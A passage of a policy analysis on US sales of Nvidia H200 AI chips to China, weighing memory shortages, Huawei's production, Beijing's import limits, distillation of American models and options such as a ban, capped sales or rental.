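Senators spent much of the hearing on this one relationship, but the problem is wider. The January rule requires the exporter to describe the physical security of the Chinese buyer's building but sets no conditions for the exporter's own employees. BIS could require sales staff to report close relationships with customers, as many governments require of people who handle secrets. Nvidia says it has created new posts to oversee compliance and national security.

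Foreign spies would want Nvidia's secrets even if it sold nothing to China, and a corrupt employee would be worth even more to smugglers under a total ban. There is therefore little evidence that exports make spying and employee corruption worse. The US government's conflict between collecting revenue from chip exports and judging their risks is better documented, because the government openly announced its share of the revenue.

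### Chips lost to other customers

When AI chips are scarce, selling them to China leaves fewer for other buyers. Hiscott notes that American AI companies have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supplies. The January rule guards against this with the 50% cap and the exporter's promise not to delay American orders or divert factory capacity.

These conditions protect only customers in the United States, not a hospital in Germany or a university in Japan, although both countries are allies. The rule also does not help an American laboratory that has given up ordering chips because it cannot afford them during a shortage, since it has no order to delay.

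Memory is another weak point. The promise about production covers "global foundry capacity", meaning the factories that make processors, but other companies make the fast memory that sits beside them. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory and a B200 uses eight. The six million stacks in a million H200s would be enough for 750,000 B200s, which would have about 1.7 times the total computing speed. If memory were the only thing in short supply, and the two chips could use the same stacks, America and its allies would lose more computing power than China gained. The rule against delaying American orders might still prevent some of this, but only if someone could trace a late delivery to a memory shortage.

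The effect so far has been small. Nvidia sold few H200s to China before it stopped shipping them, and some came from existing stock that most American buyers might not have wanted because they prefer Blackwell chips. The White House also insists that the most advanced American chips go to American innovators.

The most overlooked risk may be that exported chips use up scarce memory and then sit idle. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, they contain 3.6 million stacks of that memory. The memory shortage is well documented, but showing that a particular export delayed a particular customer would require the order books of Nvidia and its memory suppliers, which are not public.

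## How much of the danger depends on the exports?

Selling H200s to China adds to a threat only if China could not have done the same thing without them. Many of the harms described so far take so few chips that China could cause them without the exports. It has enough chips, including Huawei's, to train a targeting model, score Uyghurs or run fake accounts. Exports matter for work that takes many thousands of chips, where they could let China do more or do it sooner.

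Differences in compute can be roughly converted into months of software progress. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, doubling a country's compute is equivalent to about eight months of software progress. A million H200s would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total from 2.8 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, which is equivalent to about three and a half months (8 × log₂(3.8 ÷ 2.8)). Rhodium Group's combination of tight controls would halve China's compute relative to America's in 2027, which is equivalent to about eight months.

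These are national averages, and a single developer that received 100,000 H200s at once could gain far more. The conversion also applies only to training. For inference, a third more chips means a third more agents running or messages read, for as long as the chips last.

### The case for selling

President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. Allowing the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips was a compromise.

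The commercial argument for exports is mostly about software. Engineers program Nvidia's chips through the company's CUDA platform, and much of their CUDA code needs extra work to run on Huawei's chips. As long as Chinese developers use CUDA, the models they publish will tend to run best on American hardware, which gives a company in Jakarta that downloads one a reason to buy Nvidia chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

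Supporters of the exports add that Chinese revenue pays for research on the next generation of chips. They also argue that a ban gives Huawei a protected market, whose customers fund it and find the faults in its products. In their view, the United States gains a few years from the controls and then faces a stronger competitor it cannot influence.

### The case against selling

Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that the H200 was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years, and that Huawei could produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's total computing power. He also worried that, with enough chips, Chinese companies could build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud providers outside China, which they had not yet done.

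Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the same think tank, doubts that sales would keep China dependent. She argues that Beijing wants to be self-sufficient as soon as possible and buys foreign chips to learn how to do without them.

Their colleague Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that commercial competition in AI will last a long time, but military competition could peak much sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, though it is unclear whether he intends to. If they are right, weakening Huawei by 2030 would be too late. Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January 2026 that H200 sales would speed up China's military modernisation. CSET's Bresnick likewise values the controls for the time they gain.

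Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Someone mainly worried about what could happen in the next two years has good reason to oppose the sales, while someone who mainly fears that Huawei will be dominant in the 2030s might accept some danger now to prevent it.

### How close is Huawei?

The Trump administration is right that Huawei can build a comparable system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly the same as 300 H200s. It uses much more electricity per calculation than H200s do, but China has plenty of electricity.

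Huawei struggles to make enough of them. According to its published plans, each chip in the Ascend 950 series performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of 8,000, half the H200's and well below the 910C's 12,000 or so. Huawei's reported 2026 output of 750,000 of its newest chips would then equal about 380,000 H100s, close to the CNAS estimate of 390,000. The H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong would equal a year and a half of that output.

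Some of the earlier output also relied on foreign manufacturing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies for companies acting for Huawei. A 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for a million chips.

Memory is now the tightest limit. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, although Huawei ships its own without naming the source. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory, and smugglers bring HBM into China through Hong Kong and by using decoy processors.

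Huawei may overcome the memory shortage. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a planned design with twice the data-connection density of the Korean companies' current products. But a design can be years away from mass production, and the shortage is already raising chip prices. Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%.

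At that price, Chinese buyers pay about $74,000 for the arithmetic speed of one H200, compared with the $30,000 assumed earlier for a legal H200. The 950DT does better in inference, because its memory is only about a sixth slower than the H200's by Huawei's figures.

### Can Chinese companies train on Chinese chips?

Chinese developers can train large models on domestic chips, but the best-known ones have preferred not to. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, on about 6,000 of its own chips. Zhipu has also trained a model on domestic chips.

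DeepSeek had a worse experience with Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but training kept running into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy. It does not describe the signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If the report is right, it weakens both sides' arguments, because Chinese chips were not good enough for the leading developers and the controls did not stop them from using better ones.

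Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. China's premier, Li Qiang, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng have both named American controls as a constraint. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%. Such statements help companies that want import permits or an excuse for being behind, so prices are better evidence.

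By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. That is about $112,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and about three times the price a year earlier. The worldwide memory shortage explains part of the rise. Even so, the price is hard to reconcile with James's August headline that Chinese-made chips were cornering the country's market. Buyers with good alternatives would not pay that much for a chip that first shipped in 2024.

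### Beijing's own limits

Washington never had the option of flooding China with chips, because Beijing decides how many enter the mainland. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne reports that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

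So Beijing is importing American chips for training, which Huawei's chips do worst, and keeping the faster-growing inference market for Huawei. Lutnick's plan is therefore unlikely to succeed, at least in inference. It may still keep Chinese researchers on CUDA for training, but only until Huawei's chips are good enough. The policy fits Liu's description of a government that buys chips now so that it can stop buying them later.

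The revenue argument looks weak too. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter was about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The company spent less than $20 billion on research and development in the financial year to January 2026. Its data-centre revenue in a single quarter is now more than five times that amount.

China could still be a large customer for weaker products. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If each card had the H20's arithmetic speed, the order would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026 and almost six times the licensed H200 sales. The cards may not all be delivered, and they would be much less useful for training a large model because graphics cards usually have slower memory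 and weaker links between cards. But policymakers who consider only the H200 could miss most of the American computing power that China legally buys.

### Would sales slow Huawei down?

Selling chips to China could leave it with less computing power in the long run if imports took enough business from Huawei. Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of 390,000 H100s this year and would double its output every year without H200 imports, but importing a million H200s in the first year cuts that growth to 80% a year.

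| Total added after | Without imports | With a million H200s and slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39 million | 1.39 million |
| 2 years | 1.17 million | 2.09 million |
| 3 years | 2.73 million | 3.36 million |
| 4 years | 5.85 million | 5.63 million |

In this example China is better off with the imports for three years and slightly worse off in the fourth. If growth fell only to 95% a year, the imports would still leave China ahead after four years.

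Evidence from 2026 suggests that exports have little effect on China's own chip production. Huawei is short of memory, customers are paying rising prices for the chips it can make, and Beijing reserves much of the market for it. Under these conditions, an imported H200 adds almost its full capacity to China's computing power. Beijing also set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so it would probably keep paying for a domestic industry whatever Washington did.

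The sellers' argument was stronger in 2022. Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia chips then, and the controls gave them a reason to work with Huawei, which the Chinese government had never managed to do. Reopening sales cannot undo this, since these companies now know that the US government may restrict sales again.

### Distillation

A Chinese developer can also get some of the benefit of American computing without American chips by training a model on an American model's answers (distillation). On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

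Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

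Learning from those exchanges would take very little computing power. If each contained 2,000 word-pieces, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2% of the text in DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. At the speed of that training, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could process them in about three hours. Anthropic had already done the most computing-intensive work when it trained the model that wrote the answers.

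Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and the official works for a government that was accusing these companies. If the official is right, blocking fraudulent accounts might slow Chinese developers more than withholding another million chips would.

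Developers still need chips when they use distillation. They must start with a base model capable of learning from the answers, and they usually have to wait for an American company to release a model worth copying. They also need chips to run the new model. For example, distillation can help a Chinese company build a good hacking agent, but the company still needs enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it.

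### What could refusing to sell cost?

*Minerals.* China has answered American technology controls by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the rare earth controls for a year.

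Retaliation is a real risk, but a formal ban on H200s might provoke less of it than other measures would, because Beijing is already keeping most of those chips out. It has more reason to retaliate against the MATCH Act, which would cut off chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories want.

*Taiwan.* Selling China these chips gives it a little more reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, which would probably stop TSMC from making them for Nvidia. If China could not buy the chips, it would have less to lose and might even gain by cutting off the United States' supply. At the autumn rate, H200 sales would come to about $10 billion a year, while China imports roughly $400 billion worth of chips of all kinds, more from Taiwan than from anywhere else. It would lose most of that trade in a war with or without the H200s. However, the chips could also make its forces more confident of winning.

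Exports give Washington leverage, because it can threaten to stop sales only if it is selling something. A Chinese cloud company that expects another delivery has a reason to keep military customers away, and a complete ban removes that reason. But Liu argues that relaxing controls under pressure also reduces leverage, because Beijing learns that Washington will back down. Horowitz expected that China might reject the H200 and ask for Blackwell chips instead. Beijing did reject most of the H200s, which suggests that threatening to withhold them gives Washington little leverage at the moment.

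*Safety agreements.* If the two countries agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would need to check what the other's data centres were doing. The United States could require location checks or usage meters in Nvidia's chips, but not in Huawei's. Chip controls may also make Chinese officials suspect that any American safety proposal is another attempt to hold China back. Still, in November 2024, two years after the controls began, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington could also offer more chips in return for inspections, but that would work only if Beijing wanted them.

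### A ban, capped sales or rental

The main choices are to ban H200 exports, to allow limited sales of older chips, as the January rule does, or to let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres that American companies run. The table compares each with unlimited sales of H200s.

| Threat | Ban | Capped sales | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small military and police jobs | Hardly reduces it | Hardly reduces it | Hardly reduces it |
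| Better models that reach the army | Delays it by months | Delays it less | Reduces it only if operators limit training |
| Reading a whole population's messages | Reduces it | Reduces it less | Reduces it |
| Very large hacking campaigns | Reduces it | Reduces it less | Reduces it if operators watch their customers |
| Chips that stay in use after relations worsen | Prevents it for new exports | Limits the number | Prevents it |
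| A stronger Huawei | May increase it | May increase it slightly | May increase it slightly |

In theory, a ban gives the most protection, but in late 2026 it would change little. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and a new ban would probably not affect the 600,000 chips already in Hong Kong. It would mainly prevent sales from resuming if Beijing changed its policy. A ban would also stay effective for longer if it came with limits on memory and chipmaking equipment, because those limits keep Huawei from replacing the missing chips.

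The danger from capped sales depends on the size of the cap. Two hundred thousand H200s, the most that Beijing seemed willing to let in, would raise China's total by about 7% and advance its models by less than a month, using the earlier conversion. A million would advance them by three and a half months. The rule also allows separate quotas for other chips, so a single limit on all the computing power sold to China, including graphics cards, would control the total better. Even under a low cap, the buyer holds the chips, and control over who uses them depends on the buyer's promises.

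Renting chips out instead of exporting them keeps them out of the customer's possession, and the operator can cut off access at any time. Rented chips are also poorly suited to state surveillance, since China's police are unlikely to send a population's private messages to an American data centre. But a Chinese company could move its ordinary work to rented chips abroad, which would free its Huawei chips at home for the police.

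The bigger weakness of rental is that a customer can train a model and download it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November rule also removed the export classification for AI model parameters. A licence would therefore have to address such downloads directly, for example by limiting the size of training runs. A data centre now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s, so Washington could attach such conditions without a new law.

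How Washington handles chip rentals may matter more than what it does about the H200. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. That is more than four times what Nvidia would make in a year from licensed sales to China at the autumn rate. Some of the lost revenue would come from chips for non-Chinese users, since the rule also burdens other customers in five countries. But even if only a third came from chips for Chinese users, those rented chips would be worth more to Nvidia than the licensed H200s. They would probably be worth more to Chinese developers too, because many of the rented chips would be Blackwells.
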